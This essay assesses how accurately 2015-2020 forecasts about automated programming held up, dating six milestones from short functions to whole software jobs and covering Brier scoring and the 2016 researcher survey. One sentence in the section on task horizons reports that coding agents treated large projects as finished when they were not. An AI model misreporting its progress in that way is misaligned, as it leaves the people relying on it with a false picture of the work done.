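# How well experts forecast the timeline of automated programming

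## What is automated programming, and what makes a forecast of it checkable?

In automated programming, a machine writes a computer program from a description of what the program should do. The ambition is about as old as the computer. In *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, Solar-Lezama (2018) quotes Alan Turing arguing in 1945 that any programming work that became quite mechanical could go to the machine. He also notes that the makers of FORTRAN, a 1950s programming language, promoted it as an "automatic coding system" that would let an IBM computer code problems for itself. FORTRAN saved people a great deal of work, but they still wrote the programs, in a more convenient notation, and few would now call that automated programming.

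Between 2015 and 2020, many people predicted when machines would take over more of the work of programming. Machine-learning researchers answered surveys, users of forecasting sites posted probabilities, executives talked about their products, and labour economists estimated which occupations were at risk. Enough has happened by December 2026 to check many of these predictions. Checking them takes some care because "machines will write code" can mean several things, and many of the people who said it gave no date.

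### From a description to a program

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a description of what it should do. The description can be a formal rule, a set of examples or plain language. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, works from examples. If a user types "Smith, J." beside "John Smith" in a column of full names, FlashFill searches through small text-editing programs for one that turns "John Smith" into "Smith, J." It then runs that program on the rest of the column, so "Mary Jones" becomes "Jones, M."

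A synthesizer searches for a program, whereas a compiler applies fixed rules to translate a program that a person has already written. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) point out in *Program Synthesis* that millions of the programs FlashFill can choose from may fit that single example. A program that prints "Smith, J." for every name would fit it, for instance. To rule out such programs, either the user supplies another example or the designers build in a preference for sensible programs.

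In code generation, a model trained on existing text and code writes source code, usually from a plain-language request. Codex, which OpenAI described in July 2021, is the standard early case. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave it the name of a function, `incr_list`, a one-sentence description asking for a list with every element raised by 1, and two worked examples. Codex supplied the missing line, `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, by predicting which text was likely to come next, one fragment at a time, without searching for a program that fitted the examples. The researchers then ran unit tests, which compare a function's output with the right answer. A single attempt had a 90% chance of passing for this function and a 0.5% chance for a harder one that had to unscramble text.

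The two terms overlap, and Chen and colleagues presented Codex as progress on program synthesis. The difference still matters for forecasting. In 2017, Gulwani and colleagues covered the four leading techniques, all forms of search or deduction, and gave neural networks a subsection. Anyone who judged the field's prospects by its main line of work was looking at methods quite unlike the one behind Codex.

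### What the methods of 2015 to 2020 could do

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so researchers kept the search manageable by using smaller languages, such as one for editing short strings, which has far fewer possible programs than Python. Within such limits, synthesizers could produce impressive results. Solar-Lezama lists a fast method for multiplying matrices and algorithms for maintaining some fairly intricate data structures among those produced by 2018. Without such limits, there could be far too many programs to search. Gulwani and colleagues describe a leading system that could explore a space of 10^79 programs, and note that finding an expert's version of MD5, a common routine for fingerprinting files, would mean exploring 10^5943. They judged synthesis "rarely applicable to industrial-size projects".

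DeepCoder was the best-known attempt to speed up the search with a neural network. Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016), in *DeepCoder*, defined a small language with 34 functions for handling lists of whole numbers, such as sorting a list or keeping only its negative entries. One of their examples has this input and output:

- Input: -17, -3, 4, 11, 0, -5, -9, 13, 6, 6, -8, 11
- Output: -12, -20, -32, -36, -68

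A person might notice that the outputs are all negative, all divisible by 4 and in descending order. The four-step program that produces them keeps the negative numbers, multiplies each by 4, sorts them and reverses the order. The researchers trained a network on generated programs to pick up such clues. Given five input-output pairs, it assigned each of the 34 functions a probability of appearing in the program, and an ordinary search then tried the likely functions first. For three-step programs, these predictions cut the time limit one search method needed to solve 60% of the test problems from 861 milliseconds to 27.

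That is a real speedup on small problems. Balog and colleagues acknowledged that DeepCoder could handle only the simplest problems on programming-contest websites, and that its language could not express loops. They also tried having a network write the whole program piece by piece, with no separate search to guide. This matched the other techniques only on programs of one or two steps. They did not rule out that a better network might do more. The evidence in 2016 favoured guided search, but five years later Codex wrote programs piece by piece.

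Working programmers had code completion tools, which suggest the next bit of code as they type. Most offered only the name of a function or its arguments. In *IntelliCode Compose*, Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues (2020) describe a Microsoft system that suggested up to a whole line, after training on 1.2 billion lines of public code. Its Python suggestions averaged 86.7% on "edit similarity", which measures how closely the suggested text matches the real text. Tabnine, a commercial rival, offered ranked lists of shorter suggestions, according to *Towards a question answering assistant for software development* (2021). But textual similarity is a weak test of whether code works. Using a standard measure of text overlap, Chen and colleagues found that broken programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than working ones did.

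Generating code from a plain description was a small research topic. Google DeepMind's *Collectible Card Game to Code Dataset*, which accompanied a 2016 paper, pairs the text on cards from games such as Hearthstone with the code that implements them. By 2020, OpenAI's general language model GPT-3 could write simple programs from descriptions, though nobody had trained it to. But when Chen and colleagues tested it on 164 short problems they had written by hand, it solved none, and Tabnine's largest free model solved 2.6% with one attempt at each. So at the end of 2020, a well-informed forecaster could draw on some striking demonstrations, but no system could reliably write even a short function.

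### Six events behind one phrase

"Machines will write code" could refer to at least six events, and it helps to give each of them a name.

1. **Short functions from a description.** A person writes a sentence or two, and the machine returns a few lines that pass tests.
2. **An assistant in everyday use.** Programmers routinely accept a machine's suggestions while they work. Price and habit matter here as well as ability.
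3. **Contest problems at the level of strong humans.** These are hard puzzles, but self-contained ones: the problem statement holds everything the solver needs, and a computer can mark the answer.
4. **Changes to real codebases.** The machine repairs a fault or adds a feature in a large existing program without breaking the rest. Solar-Lezama observes that most software development is work of this sort, while the usual picture of synthesis has the user creating something new.
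5. **Most new code written by machines.** This is a share, so it depends on what goes into the total: one company or the whole world, all lines or only those that survive review.
6. **A software job done end to end.** The machine does everything a software engineer does, including finding out what the customer wants. Gulwani and colleagues note that users often do not grasp the full scope of their own wishes until they start working with a programmer.

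The events could happen in a different order. A system that fills in routine lines could write most of a company's code and still fail a contest problem, while one that wins programming contests could be useless in a codebase of a million lines.

The sentence "AI can do the programming" can be true in 2021 and false in 2026, even though the technology has improved greatly, because "programming" can mean different things. If it means writing short functions from a description, the sentence was true in August 2021, just after OpenAI described Codex. If it means the whole of a software engineer's job, the sentence is false in December 2026, since companies still employ software engineers. A speaker who never says which event is meant can claim success when the first one happens and put off admitting failure until the last.

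### Feasible, achieved, adopted

Even a single event has three dates: when it becomes feasible, when someone publicly achieves it, and when it is adopted into ordinary use. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, which preserves the wording of a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, gives the strictest definition of the earliest date, feasibility. A task is feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to.

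FlashFill shows the gap between the later two. Its research paper dates from 2011, and the feature reached the public in Excel 2013, after which people still had to find it and start using it. We don't know when it became feasible, because nobody can directly observe what a laboratory could have done. A public achievement proves that the task was feasible by then, and perhaps years earlier if nobody had tried. This makes forecasts of feasibility hard to score. An achievement before the forecast date shows that the forecast was too late, but if the date passes without one, the forecaster can still reply that a rich laboratory could have done it and had other priorities.

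The gap between feasibility and adoption also means that two people can agree about the technology but give different dates. Researchers answering the 2016 survey were instructed to "think feasibility, not adoption" when asked about occupations. An economist estimating how many programmers will have jobs in 2030 is forecasting adoption, which cost, law and custom delay.

### How to score a forecast

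A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Quartiles are the dates for 25% and 75%. Someone who in 2016 gave an event a 25% chance by 2022, 50% by 2026 and 75% by 2035 had a median of 2026 and quartiles of 2022 and 2035. The distance between the quartiles shows how confident the forecaster was about the date. A forecaster with the same median but quartiles of 2025 and 2027 was more confident, so if the event happened in 2021, it would count more against that forecast.

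A group also has a median forecast, which can be computed in more than one way. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They fitted a curve of rising probability to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the date at which the average reached 50%. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post forecasts, takes the median of its users' forecasts and gives recent ones more weight. If three people put the chance of an event at 10%, 20% and 90%, the average is 40% but the median is 20%, because a single confident forecast moves the average much more than the median.

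Resolution is the ruling on whether and when the event happened, based on criteria fixed beforehand. If a question asks whether any program will solve 80 of 100 listed problems by the end of 2022, and one solves 83 in November 2022, the question resolves "yes". Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and prefers one about the country's score in a named annual report on freedom. Even a carefully worded question can still be annulled, in which case no one receives a score. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the share of Metaculus questions that are annulled at about 8%.

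One milestone in the 2016 survey shows how this can happen. Respondents estimated when a machine would write readable Python code for simple algorithms like quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, given only a specification of a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted. A model trained on public code has probably seen quicksort many times, and it is unclear whether "given only" rules out such a model or describes only what the user types. Respondents in 2016 had little reason to consider this ambiguity, but how it is resolved can move the resolution date by years.

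The Brier score measures error when a forecast is a probability. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the probability, square the result, and average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A forecast of 80% gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and *A Brief on Brier Scores*, from the University of Virginia Library, explains that someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, scored 0.086 on the benchmark that Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds describe in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Because the error is squared, forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying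 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

A forecaster who gives only a median date has assigned a 50% chance to the event happening by then, so the Brier score at that date is 0.25 whether or not it happens. A second measure, the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait, avoids this problem. If a forecaster in 2016 expected an event in ten years and it took five, the ratio is 0.5. Any ratio below 1 means the event came sooner than forecast. If the event has not happened yet, only a minimum ratio can be calculated. For an eight-year forecast made in 2016, that minimum is 1.25 after ten years, and it keeps rising until the event happens.

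Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives ten events a 70% chance each is well calibrated if seven of them happen. Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts. Someone who named the exact year in which machines would write short functions may have understood the field or may have been lucky, and we cannot tell which from one success. Bosse and colleagues note that each question gives only a single draw, since the event either happens or does not. Even ten questions are too few. If each event has a true chance of 70%, seven or more of the ten will happen about 65% of the time, but if the true chance is 60%, seven or more will still happen about 38% of the time. Telling the two apart with any confidence takes well over a hundred questions.

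Calibration is hard to judge from forecasts of automated programming because there are only six events. A single surprise about language models could bring several of them forward together, so even a forecaster who dated all six did not get six separate tests. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without any insight. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "yes", so a person who answered 30% to every one would be well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21, but their answers would not show which questions were more likely to resolve "yes".

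### Which statements count as forecasts

In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015), a psychologist who has spent decades checking experts' predictions, says forecasting tournaments require explicit probabilities, well-defined outcomes and well-defined time frames. Applying that whole standard to predictions from 2015 to 2020 would exclude nearly everything that executives and toolmakers said. Under a looser rule that keeps the most important parts, a statement counts as a forecast if it has a known author, a known date, an event, and either a time or a probability. The evidence for it must be a page from those years or an archived record of one, not a later recollection.

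*Will humans even write code in 2040* (Billings, McCaskey and colleagues, 2017), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, passes the rule. Its summary predicts that machines will write most of their own code by 2040, which gives a year and an event recognisable as "most new code written by machines". The body of the paper is less certain, saying only that this "might very well" be the case by 2040. It also counts existing tools that generate parts of a program from a diagram or model among the technologies that would lead to this, so there is some doubt about which code would count as written by machines.

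Words like "might" make a forecast hard to check because people interpret them differently. When the forecasting firm Good Judgment asked people what probability they would attach to a "fair chance", the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, according to *vague verbiage in forecasting*. If a forecaster gave a year and a vague word, we can use the year to calculate the ratio of actual to predicted wait, but we could only guess what probability the word meant.

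Slogans without a date, such as "programming is a dying profession", get no score, but they are worth quoting because they can show how a person was reasoning. Adding a year afterwards would be a mistake, because a sympathetic reader can always find one that fits.

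## When did machines reach each level of programming?

None of the six events happened on a single day, so each needs two dates. The earliest defensible date is the first on which a generous but sensible judge could say the event had happened. The latest is the date by which a strict judge would have to agree. It would be unfair to call a forecast that falls between the two a miss, because whether it was too early or too late depends on how the reader interprets the event.

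The dates below are for public achievement or, where the event requires it, ordinary use. Feasibility came earlier. Under the 2016 survey's one-year rule, anything a laboratory showed in July 2021 was feasible by about July 2020.

### Short functions: July 2020 to March 2023

OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and within weeks they were posting examples of it writing code. In July the developer Sharif Shameem showed a tool that used GPT-3 to turn a plain-English description of part of a web page into code. A generous judge could count these examples as reaching this level, though people post the examples that work, and GPT-3 later scored zero on the test released with Codex.

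Chen and colleagues built Codex by training GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python code, collected in May 2020 from GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. The researchers wrote the 164 test problems by hand because GitHub already held answers to many published exercises, and a model trained on GitHub might repeat them. The problems had an average of 7.7 unit tests each, and some were about as hard as a simple job interview question.

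The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts. The higher figure counts a problem as solved if any of the 100 attempts passes the tests. To estimate it, the researchers generated 200 programs for each problem and counted the number, c, that passed. They then worked out the chance that a random selection of k programs from the 200 would include at least one of those, and averaged over all the problems:

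Chance of success with k attempts = 1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose only 4 of the 200 programs pass. One attempt then succeeds 2% of the time, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds about 94% of the time. A model can therefore score well on the 100-attempt measure even for functions it nearly always gets wrong.

Reaching the higher score in practice also requires tests to pick out the program that works. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex that had extra training on stand-alone functions. When it made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. The attempt that the model rated most probable was correct for 44.5%.

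Most people would date the event to July 2021, when OpenAI published these results. A strict judge could object that a system that fails seven times in ten on the first try can't write short functions. Later models succeeded often enough to meet that objection. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists one of Codex's successors at 47.0% with a single attempt, and GPT-4 reached 67% in March 2023. By then the problems had been public for well over a year, so some of the answers may have been in the training data, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large improvement.

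### An assistant in everyday use: June 2021 to May 2024

GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an assistant that ran on a version of Codex, on 29 June 2021. It put Copilot on general sale on 21 June 2022, for $10 a month. As a programmer typed, Copilot suggested anything from part of a line to a whole function in grey text, which the programmer could accept with one key.

Before the Copilot preview, programmers were already accepting suggestions from Tabnine and IntelliCode Compose, which mostly finished a line. If finishing a line counts, the event happened before many of the forecasters made their forecasts, so the Copilot preview is a more useful starting point.

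By a strict standard, most programmers would have to be using such a tool. In Stack Overflow's yearly survey of developers, 44% of respondents were using AI tools in 2023, and 62% in May 2024. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop on AI and software engineering, cites surveys from 2025 that put the share between 83.5% and 90%. *Is AI Making Coders Obsolete?*, in Communications of the ACM, cites a GitHub survey that found 92%, including use outside work. People who answer surveys about programming tools may be keener on them than other programmers are, but this bias would have to be large to turn a minority into figures like these.

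AI programming assistants changed over these years. Ryan Salva, who led the team that developed Copilot before moving to Google, told Communications of the ACM that grey-text suggestions gave way to conversations in which programmers asked questions about their code. Next came models that change several files in response to a request, and then agents, which work by themselves while the programmer does something else. A 2018 prediction that programmers would have an AI assistant by 2022 was right, though assistants did much less in 2022 than in 2026.

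### Contest problems: December 2023 to September 2025

In a programming contest, contestants write programs to solve problems, and a computer runs each program against hidden tests. In February 2022 DeepMind announced AlphaCode, which wrote up to a million programs for a single problem. It discarded those that failed the worked examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted at most ten. This avoids the difficulty with Codex's 100 attempts, because the worked examples serve as tests for picking out promising programs.

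In 2022, DeepMind estimated from ten recent contests on Codeforces, a popular programming contest site, that AlphaCode would rank on average in the top 54.3% of entrants. That is the middle of the field, below the level of strong humans that the event requires. AlphaCode 2, which followed in December 2023, did better than an estimated 85% of entrants. That is arguably strong, but Codeforces is open to anyone, and many entrants are students who are still learning.

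In August 2025, an OpenAI system earned a gold-medal score at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the leading programming contest for school students, and would have placed sixth among 330 human contestants. In September, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the ICPC World Finals, the top contest for university teams, while the best human team solved 11.

### Changes to real codebases: December 2024 to May 2026

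Contest problems are short and self-contained. SWE-bench, released in October 2023 by researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere, is closer to ordinary programming work. Its 2,294 tasks come from the history of 12 popular Python projects. In each task, a model receives a past version of the whole codebase and a real report of a bug or missing feature, and must change the code to address it. The model succeeds if the changed code passes the tests that the project's programmers wrote for the real fix and still passes the other tests.

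In the first results, Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved only 1.96% of the tasks when it had to rely on a keyword search to find the relevant files, and 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the real fix had changed. Much of the field later moved to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human programmers had checked for fairness, so later scores are not strictly comparable. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its unreleased o3 model had scored 71.7% on this version, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% in February 2025. The best scores rose from the low 70s to nearly 80% during November 2025, according to *The November Revolution*. By mid-2026, *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, described the test as saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the top for the test to separate them. Saturation can happen below 100% because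 some tasks in a test like this are ambiguous or impossible.

The high scores are hard to trust because they may reflect memory as well as skill at repairing code. Every task comes from a public project, and the accepted fix is usually on GitHub, so a model trained on a later version of the project may have seen the answer. Chen and colleagues avoided this contamination by writing their own problems. Nobody can tell how much of a score of 80% comes from memory.

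Evidence from inside companies is useful because a model can't remember the fix for a fault that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge guessed that this work would have taken a person four years.

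Anthropic sells Claude, so it picked favorable examples. But by May 2026 Claude was also writing most of the code that Anthropic merged into its own products, which would suffer if the code didn't work. A generous judge could accept December 2024 as the date, when OpenAI announced o3's score on SWE-bench Verified, but even a strict judge who rejects SWE-bench would have to accept May 2026.

### How long a task can a model finish?

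SWE-bench tasks are mostly small, but METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has a measure that covers larger ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, then gives models the same tasks. A model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for people, and a curve fitted to the results gives the task length at which the rate reaches 50%. The horizon is based on how long people take, so a model with a five-hour horizon may take only a few minutes to do a five-hour task.

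According to Anthropic's summary of the results, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that. METR then began to run out of tasks and could only put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results, using much longer tasks that METR had added. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a work week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is consistent with the increase from four minutes to 40 hours between March 2024 and November 2026, which is about nine doublings in 32 months, or one every three and a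 half months.

The rate of improvement is better established than any single time horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reruns METR's analysis without treating the human completion times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times about as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

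Equal multiples of the time horizon may not mean equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all nearly equally difficult for an AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the horizon's rapid early growth came from crossing this range.

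Progress also depends heavily on the kind of task. In early 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* described two large software projects in which AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, after one or two hours of written guidance from a person. The agents could write their own tests, see what failed and try again as often as necessary, so they could usually recover from a bad decision. The post estimated that the time horizon on such work was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. For tasks chosen at random from an AI company's work, it estimated a horizon a half or a third as long as METR's. The code from the two projects was poor, and the agents tended to treat the work as finished when it wasn't.

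### Most new code: around the end of 2025 at one company, still open for the world

Companies like to announce how much of their code AI writes, and they count it in ways that make the figures hard to compare.

Google's figures for the share of its code written by AI depend heavily on the method of measurement. In June 2024, its researchers reported that AI completed 50% of code characters. They divided the number of characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the number they either accepted or typed, excluding pasted text. In October 2024, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The two figures measure different things, so the lower one in October doesn't show that Google's use of AI fell.

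Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI tools had generated 20% to 30% of the code in the company's internal repositories, according to Communications of the ACM. He probably meant new code, though taken literally the figure includes code written decades ago. He did not explain how it was measured.

Anthropic has given more exact figures. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This is, if anything, an undercount, because the tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that ordinary software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, which include scripts and experiments that never reach the main codebase. Claude's share of merged lines passed half at some point between February 2025 and May 2026.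 Linear growth would put the crossing around the end of 2025. The growth was surely not linear, but that is a reasonable earliest date for the crossing at one company.

Claude's share of code can rise without people writing less. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If a fifth of that did not come from Claude, that fifth alone would be 1.6 times everything the engineer merged per day in 2024. Much of Claude's code is work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as small tools and long-postponed tidying.

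OpenAI's best-known figure, 99.8%, is higher than the others but measures something different. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes research that compared the use of ChatGPT with that of Codex, by then the name of OpenAI's platform for coding agents. Among OpenAI's employees, Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens, the fragments of text that models produce. Agents produce vast amounts of text as they work, and little of it becomes code that anyone keeps. The figure also excludes code that people type themselves.

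None of this settles the question for programmers worldwide. The best independent estimate comes from Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, who trained a detector to recognise AI-written Python on GitHub. They estimated that at the end of 2024, AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions added by contributors in the United States and about 12% of those added by contributors in China. Those estimates are two years old, which is a long time in this field, but there is some indirect evidence of what has happened since. Anthropic notes that programmers and their tools made about a billion commits, or saved batches of changes, on GitHub in 2025, which is about 19 million a week. By mid-2026 there were 275 million a week. If people were still making 19 million commits a week by hand, they would account for only 7% of the new total.

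That makes it quite likely that machines wrote most of the new code on GitHub by mid-2026. But a commit can be one line or ten thousand, some commits come from routine scripts, and much of the new code may be experiments that nobody will run. Banks, governments and manufacturers also keep much of their code elsewhere, and Burns and colleagues report that adoption has lagged in the kind of old systems these organisations depend on. There is not yet a defensible latest date for the event in the world as a whole.

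### A software job done end to end: not yet

The most detailed evidence on whole jobs comes from OpenAI, which has an incentive to automate them. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents complete tasks assigned by its researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers may also have got better at choosing which tasks to hand over, since the mix changed during those months.

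These rates are far lower than METR's work-week horizon would suggest. The best models succeed about half the time on METR tasks that take a human 40 hours, while OpenAI's agents succeed less than half the time on tasks that take two to four hours. The measures differ in several ways, but the most likely reason for the gap is that METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to check, whereas tasks inside a company depend on other people's systems and partly stated requirements. If a job consisted of five such tasks, each with an independent 46% chance of success, an agent would complete all five about 2% of the time.

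Success rates also varied widely around the average. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The agents did worse on the work that most resembles ordinary software engineering. Cost is another obstacle to handing over a whole job. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000.

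Agents most lack judgment about what to do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, showed models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

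Somebody also has to find out what the customer wants. Burns and colleagues argue that plain-language requests leave out important conditions, and that current tools do little to draw them out. They add that code that works correctly often falls short on security, speed or numerical accuracy. Code that no person wrote is also harder to maintain, because nobody remembers why it is the way it is.

The event requires machines to do the rest of a programmer's job as well as write the code. A generous judge might point to the months-long projects that Redwood Research described, but those agents had a clear target chosen by a person, and they had no customers or colleagues. Anthropic quotes an employee who had not written any code for about five months because machines wrote it, but who was still doing a job there.

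### The outcome dates

| Event | Earliest defensible date | Latest defensible date |
|---|---|---|
| Short functions from a description | July 2020: developers post demonstrations with GPT-3 | March 2023: GPT-4 solves 67% of the Codex test problems at the first attempt |
| An assistant in everyday use | June 2021: GitHub opens the Copilot preview | May 2024: 62% of developers in Stack Overflow's survey use AI tools |
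| Contest problems at the level of strong humans | December 2023: AlphaCode 2 beats an estimated 85% of Codeforces entrants | September 2025: OpenAI's system solves all 12 ICPC problems |
| Changes to real codebases | December 2024: OpenAI announces that o3 scores 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified | May 2026: Claude writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic merges |
| Most new code written by machines | Around the end of 2025: Claude's share passes half at Anthropic (interpolated) | Open in December 2026 for the world as a whole |
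| A software job done end to end | Not reached by December 2026 | Not reached by December 2026 |

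## What did machine-learning researchers predict in the 2016 and 2019 surveys?

Two surveys of machine-learning researchers contain the best-documented forecasts of automated programming from these years. Grace and colleagues ran the first in May and June 2016. They emailed the 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, and 352 (21%) replied, most of them from universities. The survey took about 12 minutes and covered topics from folding laundry to human extinction, so respondents can't have spent long on the future of programming.

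### The quicksort question

Grace and colleagues asked about 32 specific tasks, and each researcher received four of them at random. Only one task involved writing code. It required a machine to write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort". The machine had to produce a program that sorts lists, not just sort a list itself, given only a definition of a sorted list and a few examples of lists "undergoing sorting by quicksort".

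Quicksort picks one number, moves the smaller numbers in front of it and the larger ones behind it, and then does the same within each group. Given 5, 2, 8, 1, 9, 3, it might pick the 5 and get 2, 1, 3, 5, 8, 9. Picking the 2 from the first three numbers then gives 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 9. An example of a list "undergoing sorting" is presumably a sequence like this, and the machine would have to work out the method from it.

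Thirty-six people answered, and their combined median was 8.2 years, or about August 2024. If Codex counts, the event happened in July 2021, after about five years, so the ratio of actual to predicted wait is 0.6. Strictly, the researchers were forecasting when it would be feasible, which it was by about July 2020, so the ratio could be as low as 0.5.

The researchers were less wrong than those ratios suggest, because they were very unsure. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recalculated the quartiles from the same answers and got early 2019 and mid-2036. On the recalculated curve, the researchers gave the event roughly a one-in-three chance of happening by July 2021, so Codex arrived earlier than they expected but well within the range they thought likely.

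### One set of answers, three dates

The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, gives a different date for the researchers' prediction of the same milestone, 2026, even though he used the same survey.

Grace and colleagues put every question about timing in two ways. About half of the respondents got what we can call the year question: how many years until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that this is feasible? The rest got the probability question: how likely is it to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years? For the Python milestone, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists these median answers:

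- **Year question (17 people):** 3 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50%, and 20 years for 90%.
- **Probability question (19 people):** 50% within 10 years, 79% within 20, and 90% within 50.

Alexander added the ten years from the year question to 2016, while Grace and colleagues used answers from both groups. The wording can't fully explain the gap, because the median answer to both questions was a 50% chance at ten years. Most of the gap must come from Grace and colleagues averaging everyone's probability curves.

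Confident early forecasts make such an average reach 50% sooner. Suppose two people think the chance reaches 50% in year 10, and a third is certain the event will happen by year 5. The median of their dates is still year 10, but the average probability reaches 50% when the first two people's probability reaches 25%, which could be years earlier. The survey answers varied about as much, with people asked for probabilities giving the Python milestone anywhere from a 0% to a 100% chance of being feasible by 2026.

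Zhang and colleagues used a third method on the 2016 answers and got 2031. They described each person's curve with two numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale, and took the median of each separately. They preferred this method partly because extreme answers affect it less. But the two medians can come from different people, so together they may describe a curve unlike any respondent's. For this milestone, 2031 makes the group look more sceptical than it was, because the typical respondent gave an even chance by 2026 whichever question they got.

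The dates below come from averaged curves unless otherwise noted. Grace and colleagues published this method, and Zhang and colleagues also applied it to both surveys, so the two sets of dates are comparable.

### A short program in eight years, a researcher's job in eighty or more

Some respondents also estimated when machines could do an AI researcher's whole job better and more cheaply than a person. Grace and colleagues report medians of 80 years for people who took their first degree in Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America. An AI researcher's job differs from a software engineer's, but it includes a lot of programming and is the closest item in the survey to a complete software job.

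The same population of researchers expected machines to be able to write quicksort within about a decade, but to replace AI researchers only in about a century. They were right that doing the job would take longer than writing the program, though it is much too early to say whether the wait will be close to 80 years.

The estimates of 80 to 124 years are also much less reliable than they look, because the answers depended on how the question was worded. AI Impacts lists simple medians for each wording. People asked for a number of years gave a 50% chance of automating AI research within 50 years, or by 2066, while those asked for a probability gave a 10% chance over the same period.

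Other answers contradict each other. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined medians were 45 years for all tasks and 122 years for all occupations. A machine that can do every task can presumably do an AI researcher's job, yet respondents expected that job to be automated later than all tasks.

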